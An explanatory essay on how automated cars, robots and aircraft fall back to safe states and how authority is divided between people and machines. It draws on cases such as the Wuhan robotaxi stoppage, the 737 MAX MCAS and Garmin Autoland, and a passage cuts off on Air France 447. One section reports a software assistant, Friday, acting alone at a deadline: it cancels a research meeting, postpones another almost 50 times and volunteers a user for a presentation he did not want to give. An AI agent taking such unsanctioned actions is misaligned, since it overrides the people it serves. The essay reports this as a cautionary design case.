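An aeroplane in flight cannot easily reach a minimal risk condition. It can circle only until its fuel runs out, and a hovering drone is similarly limited by its battery. The only stable end state is on the ground, and landing requires more precise control than cruising. Even Garmin Autoland, which can land a light aircraft when the pilot is incapacitated, must first navigate to a runway.

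Aircraft fallbacks therefore keep the machine flying with fewer inputs. If the airspeed readings become unreliable, pilots set a known nose angle and engine power, which together produce a roughly predictable speed without relying on the airspeed probes. By contrast, a drone that flies home when it loses its radio link needs an accurate position estimate, so this response would be dangerous if its position estimate were also wrong.

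The F-16 fighter's runtime assurance system continuously predicts whether a standard recovery, rolling level and pulling up hard, would still clear the ground. If the pilot waits until it is almost too late, the system flies the recovery itself. Like an airliner's terrain warnings, it depends on the aircraft's computed position, so a position error could make it pull up for no reason or fail to detect a mountain in its path.

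Air France 447 shows the drawback of a strict rule for switching back. When ice blocked the airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers changed to simpler control laws that lacked automatic protection against a stall. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the aircraft stayed in the simpler laws until it hit the sea a little over three minutes later. Staying in those laws stopped the controls from switching back and forth as readings came and went, but it also kept the stall protection from coming back.

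### The Wuhan stoppage

Treating a stop as safe assumes that other road users can see the vehicle and go round it, and that nobody urgently needs the space. How long the vehicle stays there also matters. Those assumptions failed for many cars at once in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026.

More than 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the streets of Wuhan. Police attributed this to a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). One passenger read on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone. Others were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The Standard's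 *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a Reuters report, cites local media accounts of passengers who were inside for nearly two hours.

Later accounts describe a more dangerous evening than the first police statement suggested. Electronic Times (2026), a South Korean newspaper, and a column on the Chinese news site ifeng.com (2026) both reported rear-end collisions. Electronic Times also reported that the emergency call function did not work properly in some cars. The ifeng.com column says the cars stopped because they lost their connection to their cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" rule to stop on the spot. The police did not give that explanation in their early statements. If it is right, the cars did what their designers intended, and their sensors may have been working normally throughout.

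Following drivers might not have been able to stop in time. By a rough calculation, a driver at 80 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 69 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until it is 50 metres away, the driver hits it at 58 km/h. Hazard lights help only if the driver can see them from further away.

A machine that loses its connection does not always have to stop. In Zhong and colleagues' design, the shield and the stopping manoeuvre run on the robot, so if the link drops, the robot loses the learned ranking but continues under the same safety rules. According to the ifeng.com column, a draft Chinese national standard completed in June would similarly require cars' onboard systems to respond sensibly when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

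### Driverless cars at emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of the US road safety regulator NHTSA (2026), wrote to developers of driverless systems that their vehicles had blocked ambulances and firefighters, driven into active emergency scenes, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. He called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". A simple rule to stop whenever in doubt would keep more cars out of emergency scenes, but would also leave more of them blocking emergency crews.

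Morrison did not identify the companies or the incidents. CNA's *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says*, also from Reuters, cites reports from Texas that a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building in late May. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Is Sick Of Self-Driving Cars Getting In The Way* reports that the letter followed a closed-door meeting between NHTSA and first responders.

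Morrison said he would schedule meetings with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, and warned that the agency would continue to use its enforcement powers. The agency had not opened a safety investigation into the issue when Axios published *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* later that month. On 31 July, according to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA invited comments on topics for new voluntary guidance, including a possible chapter on interactions with emergency responders. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027. NHTSA said in its announcement of the letter, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, that it had also begun work on performance standards for automated vehicles. Guidance is not binding, so cars will probably encounter many more emergency scenes before a federal rule governs how they behave there.

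### When to stop in place

A damaged state estimate is a good reason to stop, because any further movement depends on that estimate, whereas engineers can verify a braking manoeuvre in advance. Moving to a better place can injure people, as it did in San Francisco in October 2023. Another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact. Following its rule for side impacts, the robotaxi pulled over towards the kerb and dragged her about six metres. Cruise then recalled its fleet to update the software so that the cars would stay stopped after more kinds of crash.

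Critics reply that developers count a stop as safe because the vehicle is no longer moving, while other people bear the risk. Morrison pointed out that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail. Amy Witherite, a trial lawyer, told Axios that Waymo calls every bad night an isolated incident but that the incidents form a track record. Waymo declined to comment. The critics' argument is stronger when many cars share a fault, as in Wuhan or the San Francisco blackout, because each additional stopped car makes it harder for staff to reach the others.

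The two sides are mostly describing different situations, and an example with invented figures shows where the boundary lies. Suppose a car stopped in a traffic lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit each minute, and a car on the hard shoulder has a tenth of that. If help takes 20 minutes, the risk is about 2% in the lane and 0.2% on the shoulder, so creeping to the shoulder is worthwhile if the chance of hitting someone on the way is below 1.8%. If help takes one minute, that limit falls to 0.09%. The example treats all collisions as equally harmful, but it shows that the right choice depends on how quickly help arrives as well as on the quality of the car's state estimate.

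Stopping in place is therefore right when the machine cannot tell what is immediately around or beneath it, especially after a collision. It is also right when traffic is slow and help is near. The critics are right when the machine can still detect nearby obstacles, as it may after losing only a remote link, and stopping would leave it in fast traffic or in an ambulance's path. The hardest case is a car whose sensors have failed in a dangerous place. The car cannot solve that problem once it is there, so it has to slow down or leave the road while its sensors still work, or someone nearby has to be able to move it. Jalopnik raised the concern that plans to let manufacturers remove brake pedals and levers would leave responders without an obvious way to move the car.

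### Conditions for resuming

A stopped machine should set off again only when the cause of the stop is gone and it has a fresh position from a source that the fault did not affect, even if its readings already look normal. It also has to check the space around it, since passengers may have climbed out or firefighters may be working beside the wheels. Regulation 157 leaves the decision to a person. After a minimum risk manoeuvre ends in a standstill, the car may not move off without manual input, and the driver must restart the vehicle before the automated system will work again. A driverless taxi has nobody on board to do this, which is one reason the British questions about duties after a stop matter.

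When a fleet stops because of a shared fault, restarting every car before the fault is fixed can make them all stop again together. Restarting a few cars first limits the damage but keeps the rest off the road for longer. In Wuhan, the pause lasted months. The ifeng.com column reported on 9 July that most of the cars were still under covers in remote car parks, and argued that Baidu had to prove they could cope safely without a connection before the city would trust them again. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported on 23 July that China had authorised robotaxis again.

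## Deciding whether the person or the machine has authority

Regulation 157 leaves the restart to the driver, when the car is stationary and only the driver is controlling it. In a moving vehicle, a person and a machine may give different commands, so designers have to decide in advance whose command takes effect and when that changes.

### Trading control and sharing it

Sheridan and Verplank's two arrangements are trading control and sharing it. When person and machine trade control, everyone can know who is in charge, but the person has to be ready at the moment of transfer. Sharing control avoids a sudden transfer, but the person may be unsure which movements are their own.

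The simplest way to share control is to blend the two commands:

command = (1 − α) × person's command + α × machine's command

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the machine's share of the steering command. Suppose a remote operator is steering the medicine robot around a trolley in the middle of the corridor. The operator steers 20 degrees to the left and the software steers 20 degrees to the right. If α is 0.5, the robot drives straight into the trolley. Blending is safe only when both have chosen to pass on the same side, so designers can have the software infer the operator's choice first and plan its own path on that side. They can also pass the operator's commands through a safety filter instead of blending them.

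Designers can set α by reliability, much as a Kalman filter weighs a prediction against a measurement. If the operator's steering errors have a standard deviation of 6 degrees and the machine's have 3, the machine's share is 36/(36 + 9), or 0.8. If smoke raises the machine's standard deviation to 12 degrees, its share should fall to 36/(36 + 144), or 0.2. But if the machine still reports 3 degrees, it keeps 80% of the control even though it now steers less accurately than the operator.

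Force feedback lets the person feel what the machine is contributing. A motor pushes the steering wheel or joystick towards the position the software has computed, and the vehicle follows the control's actual position. Suppose the software's steering angle differs from the driver's by 10 degrees. If the motor applies 0.2 newton metres per degree, the driver feels 2 newton metres and can easily hold the wheel still. At 1 newton metre per degree, the driver has to resist 10 newton metres, which takes effort. This torque per degree, called the stiffness, sets the machine's authority, and the software can lower the stiffness when its sensors get worse. Force feedback works only when the person's hands are on the control. It works poorly for remote driving over a slow link, because a delayed push can make the control swing back and forth.

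### Comparing a handover with a safe stop

With traded control, the machine needs a rule for when to hand over control. Under the expected-cost rule, it multiplies the probability of each outcome by its severity, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the lowest total. If all failures are equally severe, that is the option least likely to fail.

In a hypothetical example, an automated car has lost a sensor. It fails 8% of the time if it carries on and 4% of the time if it makes a safe stop. A driver who is ready to take over fails 2% of the time, and one who is not ready always fails. With 6 seconds' warning, 10% of drivers are not ready, so a handover fails 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 100% = 11.8% of the time, more often than a safe stop. With 10 seconds' warning, only 1% are not ready, so a handover fails about 3% of the time, less often than a safe stop.

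| Option | Failures with 6 seconds' warning | Failures with 10 seconds' warning |
|---|---|---|
| Machine carries on | 8% | 8% |
| Safe stop | 4% | 4% |
| Handover | 11.8% | 3.0% |

Stopping is the best choice when 6 seconds are available, and handing over to the person is best when 10 are. The person is the best driver of the three in both cases, but whether they are ready matters more. Handing over is better than stopping only if the chance that the person is not ready is below about 2%.

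The better choice can change when one kind of failure does more harm than the other. If a failed handover usually means a crash at speed, and does twice the harm of a failed stop, the handover's 3% chance of failure counts as 6%, and the stop is better even with 10 seconds' warning.

A bad state estimate can also change who has authority, undetected by the software. Suppose the car computes that an obstacle is 10 seconds away when it is actually 6. The rule then selects a handover, which fails 11.8% of the time, instead of a stop, which would have failed 4% of the time. A designer who doubts the estimate should therefore use the shortest plausible warning time.

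### Asking first and acting at a deadline

The 11.8% figure assumes that the car gives up control when the time runs out, whether or not the driver is ready. The car could instead keep control until the driver responds, and stop if there is no response. A late stop is riskier than an early one, so suppose it fails 6% of the time. With 6 seconds' warning, the total is then 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 6%, or 2.4%, which is better than stopping at once. But if half of the unready drivers seize the wheel before they understand the situation and crash, the total rises to 7.1% and the advantage disappears.

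*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) calls a plan of this kind a transfer-of-control strategy. In its notation, H(5)A means asking a human, waiting up to five minutes, and then letting the software agent decide. A third kind of step, D, changes the plans of everyone involved to gain time.

Researchers at the University of Southern California developed the idea after simpler rules failed in their office. Each member of the group had a software assistant called Friday that rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch. The first version learned from examples when to ask its user. If the user did not answer, it waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. One Friday then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the limit had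 forced it to choose. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Scerri and colleagues compare strategies by their expected utility. For a strategy that asks a person and acts alone at time T, it is:

∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H − W(t)] dt + [1 − F(T)] × [Q_A − W(T)]

P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and F(T) is the probability that a reply has come by T. Q_H and Q_A are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W is the penalty for waiting. The integral covers the cases in which the person answers in time, and the remaining term covers those in which they don't.

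Setting the derivative to zero gives the best deadline. If Q_H and Q_A are constant, the agent should keep waiting as long as λ(Q_H − Q_A) is greater than W′(T). Here λ is the chance per second of a reply, given that none has come yet, and W′(T) is the number of points lost by waiting one more second. Suppose the medicine robot's operator has a 5% chance of replying in any second, and the operator's decision is worth 20 points more than the robot's. Waiting is then worth 1 point a second. If smoke is spreading and each further second loses 0.1 × T points, the robot should wait 10 seconds. If a power cut has flooded the operator with requests and the chance of a reply falls to 2% a second, the robot should wait only 4 seconds.

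Slowing down can serve as the D step. If it gives the robot eight more seconds, the deadline moves from 10 seconds to 18, but the delivery is later. The meeting with 50 postponements shows why such steps need to be planned ahead, since one longer delay would have been less of a nuisance.

The revised version of Friday planned its strategies with a Markov decision process and ran around the clock for months. Scerri and colleagues judged its decisions consistently sensible. Some users still wanted to be sure it would ask them about particular matters, so the researchers added constraints that forbid or require specific actions.

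An emergency makes the last step of H(5)A harder to justify. If the robot asked for help because its state estimate was bad, that estimate will usually be just as bad at the deadline. The cancelled research meeting was a mild case of this problem, since the time limit returned the decision to software that had been unable to make it well. For a vehicle, the last step should therefore be a fallback that needs little information, such as a stop that engineers verified in advance.

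### Learned rules for deferring to a person

Friday's first version used two decision trees, which are sets of branching yes-or-no rules that software derives from examples. One chose an action and the other decided whether to consult the user. Both learned from the user's answers, but they overgeneralised. After a few examples, one user's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

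Machine-learning researchers now often train one network both to choose an answer and to decide when to defer to a person, an approach called learning to defer. The network has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for deferring. During training, a wrong answer from either the machine or the person adds a penalty of one point, and deferring adds a small penalty for the person's time. The network then learns to defer when the person's chance of being right, minus the penalty for deferring, is higher than its own.

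Suppose the penalty for asking the operator is 0.02. In clear corridors, the software is right 97% of the time and the operator 98%, so the software should answer alone because the gain of 0.01 is smaller than the penalty. In dim corridors, the software is right 80% of the time and the operator 95%, so it should ask. This rule is more useful than asking whenever confidence is low, because it also accounts for whether the operator would do better.

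To learn whom to ask, the network needs records of how people did on similar cases, and a hospital will have few from real fires. An operator who is right 95% of the time in dim light may be no better than chance when smoke obscures the camera that the operator and the robot share. A rule trained on ordinary days would still send the question to that operator, even though the nurse in the corridor could answer it by looking at the floor.

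### When both can take control

Tessier and Dehais's definition of authority allows for different strengths of control. An agent with *access* can use a resource when it is free. An agent with *pre-emptability* can take the resource from another agent. Once an agent with a *control guarantee* has the resource, the other agent cannot take it. If the person and the machine can both pre-empt, they may keep taking control from each other indefinitely, which Tessier and Dehais call inefficient or even dangerous.

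In an experiment at ISAE, a French aerospace university, a participant supervised a distant ground robot that was searching for targets. When the robot found one, the participant took manual control to identify it on a video display. The experimenters then triggered a battery failure, and a safety procedure started driving the robot back to base. On the screen, the battery icon changed colour, the label for the driving mode blinked, and a message read "Back to base".

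Nine of the 13 participants did not realise what was happening. An eye tracker showed that they had not looked at the relevant parts of the screen. They kept trying to identify the target while the robot kept trying to return. Tessier and Dehais attribute this to attentional tunnelling, a narrowing of attention in which people ignore even relevant alarms. They argue that an authority conflict can itself cause tunnelling, because people put most of their mental effort into resolving the conflict.

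More alarms may not help someone who is already ignoring them, so in a second experiment, with 11 participants, the software replaced the video display for four seconds with a message about the battery failure. Nine participants immediately gave control back to the robot. The other two said they had understood the conflict but thought there was enough time to finish before the battery ran out.

Both samples were small. The message stated the problem more plainly than the original alarms did, so some of the improvement may have come from the wording rather than the removal of the video. The method also assumes that the machine is right. If the battery sensor had been faulty, the software would have replaced the operator's video with a false warning.

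### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots and a software function called MCAS could repeatedly take control of the horizontal stabiliser, a large tail surface. MCAS moved it to push the nose down when the wing appeared to be meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on a single sensor for that angle, according to the Indonesian investigators' report, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). A pilot could stop MCAS by pressing a trim switch on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

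On 29 October 2018 this happened more than twenty times on Lion Air flight 610, which then crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots had a way to shut the software out for good. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, two cutout switches disconnect both the pilots' electric trim and the automatic trim from the stabiliser's motor. In Tessier and Dehais's terms, the switches turn pre-emptability into a control guarantee. On the aircraft's previous flight, the crew had followed the runaway stabiliser checklist and then adjusted the trim by hand until they landed.

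Few pilots knew about MCAS before the Lion Air accident. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing rejected an indicator light for it. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 knew more about MCAS, but their aircraft crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. They used the cutout switches but could not move the stabiliser by hand at high speed. Flight recorder data show that the electric trim later worked again, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

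Investigators disagree about how much weight to give the crew's actions. The Ethiopian report gives the probable cause as repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB agrees that MCAS pushed the nose down, but says a foreign object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. It also says Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all operators four months before the crash. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the NTSB and its French counterpart both thought the report paid too little attention to the crew. The NTSB wrote that "appropriate crew management" under existing procedures would have allowed a recovery.

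Three crews are known to have faced the fault. The crew of the previous Lion Air flight recovered, which supports the NTSB's view that recovery was possible, but the other two crashed. The right to override was therefore too weak a protection, because pilots had to diagnose the fault quickly and the trim was hard to move. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, acts once per event, and lets pilots counter it with the control column.

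### Ground-collision avoidance in fighters

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system also takes control from pilots, but only for a brief recovery, after which it returns control. US Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground. Suppose a pilot is descending at 200 metres a second and a recovery would use up 400 metres of height. At 1,000 metres above the ground, the pilot still has three seconds to act before the system takes over.

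The pilot can still override the system, according to Defence Blog, so it is not guaranteed control. However, it needs no action from the pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a training manoeuvre in which the pilot lost consciousness and the system rolled the aircraft upright.

Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), written for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with 12 saves and 13 surviving pilots. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from such crashes. Both organisations helped to develop it, and a count of saves doesn't show how often it pulled up unnecessarily. Even so, in the case of the unconscious pilot, the machine almost certainly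 did better than the pilot could have.

### Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland takes control of the aircraft, chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. More than 2,500 aircraft have it (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*).

Garmin's Autoland made its first landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, with two conscious pilots on board. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that their Beechcraft King Air was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. An emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and the aircraft flew to an airport near Denver, broadcasting "pilot incapacitation" over the radio.

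The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the pilots chose to leave the system engaged and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. It cited cloud, mountains, ice, the unexplained loss of pressure and the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of Garmin's emergency systems. The pilots could cancel Autoland and take full control, or leave it on and control almost nothing, not even the radio frequency. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that a pilot flying nearby recorded one of the crew saying they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Someone else on the frequency explained that the crew could not switch without cancelling Autoland. The controller at the airport treated the aircraft as having no radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic.

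Garmin had designed Autoland for an incapacitated crew. Its executive vice president, Phil Straub, told The Air Current that a flight has little chance of ending well without a working pilot. Regulators therefore accepted lower reliability than they require of airliners' automatic landing systems. The expected-cost rule supports that decision when the crew is unconscious. To use invented figures, if Autoland failed on one landing in a hundred, it would still save nearly everyone. But if a healthy crew would fail on only one in a thousand, leaving Autoland on would be ten times as risky as flying by hand. The pilots over Colorado were somewhere between those cases, since they were conscious but wearing masks in icy cloud with an unexplained fault.

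A conscious crew may also have information that Autoland lacks. According to the FAA's 2020 notice *Emergency Autoland Overview*, Autoland does not check for closed runways, avoid other traffic or change its route when controllers ask. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns. The Air Current reports that the system also cannot abandon a landing and go round again, and that the flight manual supplement does not mention this.

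According to the same notice, Autoland checks for a pilot response after an emergency descent and activates only if there is no input. The operator's statement does not say whether the pilots received such a prompt or how they responded. An investigation could settle this and show whether Autoland took control from the pilots or they let it take control. The FAA said it was investigating. The NTSB was still gathering information to decide whether to investigate, according to a news report reposted on Aviazione Civile, an Italian aviation forum. Neither agency appears to have published findings by mid-October 2026.

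### Final human authority and machine override

One argument for giving people the final say is that someone has to answer for the result. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation automation, told The Air Current that only a person or an organisation of people can be accountable. Under US rules, the pilot in command is responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. The Air Current judges that if the King Air's landing had gone wrong, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed, even if they had lacked the information to supervise Autoland properly. Accountability is therefore a good reason to give people more information and better controls, but it does not mean that they will make the better decision.

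Another argument for giving people authority is that they can recognise a fault the designers did not foresee. The earlier Lion Air crew did this when they used switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor. But the two later crews had the same switches, and the participants at ISAE could have returned control to their robot at any time. People can use their authority only if they realise there is a conflict, have time to work out its cause and have a control that works.

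Supporters of machine override reply that sometimes nobody meets those conditions, as when a fighter pilot is unconscious. Dietrich adds that automating a whole function is generally safer than dividing it between person and machine, because full automation removes misunderstandings between the two. The King Air's safe landing is consistent with that, but one success is little evidence of reliability. Critics also worry about the long-term effect on skill. One contributor to King Air Magazine's *He Says, She Says* accepted that the pilots had let the automation do its job, but feared a culture in which pushing buttons replaces flying by hand. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills supports that concern.

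The F-16 system and MCAS both acted against pilots' commands. A false activation of the F-16 system ends after one recovery, but MCAS kept acting on the same bad reading, and its software did not use the pilots' resistance as evidence that the reading was wrong.

Suppose that 1% of activations are false, and that pilots resist 95% of false activations but only 5% of correct ones. Each time they resist, the odds of a fault rise by a factor of 19. The probability of a fault is 16% after one correction and 78% after two. The second figure would be lower in practice, because a crew that misjudges the situation once may do so again, but twenty corrections should still have been strong evidence of a fault. By contrast, a disoriented fighter pilot may resist a correct recovery almost as often as a false one, so that pilot's resistance is weak evidence of a fault.

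A machine should therefore yield more to a person who has a source of information that it lacks. In the smoky corridor, the remote operator sees only the robot's camera feed and so has weak grounds for overruling a stop. The nurse can see the floor and may know that patients are coming, so the robot should let the nurse release its brakes and push it aside. Its motors should stay off until someone confirms that it may move again.

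## Handing control to a person on board

The nurse has time to release the medicine robot's brakes because the robot has already stopped. The driver of a Level 3 car usually has to take control while the car is still moving, perhaps after watching a film for half an hour. The handover works only if the driver can take over in the time available, and it works better if the driver knows what has gone wrong.

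### From the request to stable control

Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 km/h when its sensors detect a crashed vehicle blocking the lane 194 metres ahead, 7 seconds away. The software cannot plan a way round it, so the situation is beyond what the system can handle. The times in this table are invented but typical of what researchers measure.

| Time | Event | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
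| 0 s | The car issues a takeover request | 194 m |
| 0.7 s | The driver looks up from the film | 175 m |
| 1.5 s | The driver's hands are on the wheel | 153 m |
| 2.7 s | The driver makes a first deliberate input | 119 m |
| 5 s | The driver has checked the next lane and is moving into it | 56 m |
| 6.5 s | The car is steady in the next lane | 14 m |

Takeover time ends at the event in the fourth row. An ISO standard defines it as the interval between the request and the start of manual driving. Some researchers take that start to be when the hands reach the wheel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) instead uses the first conscious input, which experimenters usually register when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of its travel.

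Drivers often make that first input before they understand the situation. Reaching for the wheel is largely a reflex, and two studies that Liang and colleagues cite found that the time people needed to get physically ready hardly varied between scenarios. Understanding takes longer because the driver has to find the hazard, judge its distance and check for cars alongside. The measurement also cannot distinguish a deliberate turn from a startled jerk, since either can move the wheel by 2 degrees.

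Time pressure can make people respond sooner without making them respond better. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given 5 seconds to take over responded after 2.10 seconds on average, while those given 7 seconds responded after 2.89 seconds. The faster group did not take over better. The experimenters recommended giving drivers at least 7 seconds, although drivers given 7 seconds still had a poor grasp of what was around them.

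### How long people take

Liang and colleagues' review of 100 articles from 2010 to 2025 cites an earlier meta-analysis of 520 cases, in which the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds. The means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Individual drivers must vary even more, because each study's figure is an average. The distributions are also right-skewed, so most people respond within a few seconds and a minority take much longer.

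Traffic accounts for some of the variation. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. Age had no significant effect in that experiment, but in another, where drivers were reading when the request came, younger drivers took 3.61 seconds and older ones took 4.33.

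Takeover times are shorter in road data than in simulators. Four manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars show means between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds and conclude that designers should be careful about applying simulator results to the road. The manufacturers' drivers were probably testing the cars and watching for trouble, whereas many participants in simulators were reading or watching videos, so the data don't show that ordinary drivers are faster on real roads.

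A time budget based on the mean takeover time is too short for drivers who respond slowly, and they are not rare. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which is right-skewed, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a median of 2.2 seconds. Suppose also that drivers need 4 seconds after their first input to steer around the obstacle.

| Time budget | Drivers with no input yet | Drivers with less than 4 seconds left after their first input |
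|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s | 37% | 100% |
| 7 s | 4% | 32% |
| 10 s | 1% | 6% |
| 14 s | 0.2% | 1% |

Almost a third of these drivers would have to rush the manoeuvre with a time budget of 7 seconds, even though the mean is only 2.72 seconds.

### Choosing a time budget

Researchers most often test a time budget of 7 seconds, but they recommend budgets from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes follow an inverted U as the budget grows. If the budget is shorter than the driver's takeover time, the driver overreacts or crashes. A longer budget improves outcomes by giving the driver time to look around before acting. Beyond some point, extra time no longer makes the takeover safer, and the overall outcome slowly declines. A very early request is inefficient and can look like a false alarm, so a driver who sees no hazard may go back to watching a film.

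The rising half of this curve is well supported, but the falling half is much less certain. Liang and colleagues present the curve as a qualitative proposal that still needs measuring. Of the eleven studies they tabulate, two tested only one time budget, and six of the other nine recommended the longest one they had tried, or longer. Those studies could not have found the peak. Part of the proposed decline reflects comfort and efficiency, which matter little in an emergency. In one study, older people preferred a budget of 45 seconds over one of 15.

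Speed matters as well, because the same number of seconds covers a different distance. One study found 7 seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend an adaptive budget:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time the driver has after the first input to complete the manoeuvre without rushing. Software can predict the takeover time from traffic conditions, steering and pedal sensors, and a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. Poor light or an obstructed view can degrade the camera's data, so the software's estimate of the driver may also be wrong.

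The proposed buffer size comes from a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology, described in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). Each of the 57 drivers took over nine times on a simulated motorway at 100 km/h, at three traffic densities and while doing memory tasks of three difficulties. The takeover request, three beeps and the message "Please Take Over!", always came 7 seconds before the car would reach a collision site. Drivers then had to change lanes, pass the site and move back.

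No drivers crashed. Denser traffic made them brake and steer more sharply, brought them closer to a collision and made them less satisfied with their performance. A harder memory task also brought them closer to a collision but did not significantly change how sharply they braked or steered. Drivers who had 5 or 6 seconds left after their first input did best. Those who finished their evasive action within a second of that input tended to rush or overreact.

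Most participants wanted more than 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues used these answers to derive a rule with a capped buffer, which adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. A driver predicted to respond in 2 seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one predicted to need 5 seconds would get 10.30. The rule has an odd step, since a driver with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds would get almost a second less than one with a predicted time of 3.

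The experiment is weaker evidence for a particular buffer than those figures suggest. The budget was always 7 seconds, so the only drivers with 5 or 6 seconds to spare were those who had responded within about 2 seconds. They may have done well because they were more skilled or more alert, or because their scenario was easier. The experiment also did not test whether having 8 or 10 seconds to spare would be better. The rule's average error in matching participants' preferred budgets was 13% lower than that of a fixed 7-second budget, but no participant drove with an adaptive budget.

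Liang and colleagues intend the rule for situations that are not time-critical and exclude cases such as another car suddenly cutting in. A damaged state estimate can make an ordinary situation time-critical. At 100 km/h, the car must detect an obstacle 232 metres away to give the driver 8.35 seconds. If heavy rain cuts its detection range to 150 metres, the driver gets 5.4 seconds. To keep the full 8.35 seconds, the car would have to slow to about 65 km/h as soon as the rain reduced its range, before detecting any obstacle.

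UN Regulation 157 instead sets a fixed minimum of ten seconds, except after a severe failure. Mercedes-Benz also gives its drivers ten seconds to take over, according to Liang and colleagues. Their adaptive rule would need no more than ten seconds if the predicted takeover time is 4.7 seconds or less. In the lognormal example, about 12% of drivers take longer than 4.7 seconds.

In the simulator, a driver who did nothing would have hit the obstacle after seven seconds, whereas under the regulation the car brakes to a standstill if the driver has not responded after ten. Braking from 100 km/h at 4 m/s² takes another 7 seconds, so the wait and the braking together need about 374 metres of clear road. The exception for severe failures is sensible, because a car that can no longer detect the road cannot safely drive on it for ten seconds. But it means that the driver may get the least time in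 the worst emergencies.

### Air France flight 447

Pilots train for years to take over from automation and usually have more time to do so than drivers, but the handover can still fail, as it did on Air France 447. The French accident investigation agency (BEA) reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night, cruising at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05, after ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected. The automatic thrust control then disconnected too, and one copilot announced that he had the controls. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he corrected the roll with large sidestick movements. He also pulled the nose up, to 11 degrees within ten seconds.

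Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said, "we've lost the speeds". He read out the warning messages in no clear order, noticed that the aircraft was climbing, and told his colleague several times to descend. His colleague lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The airspeed on the left-hand display became valid again after 29 seconds. The copilot on the left then switched his colleague's display to another source just as the original one was about to recover, which prolonged the false reading on that display.

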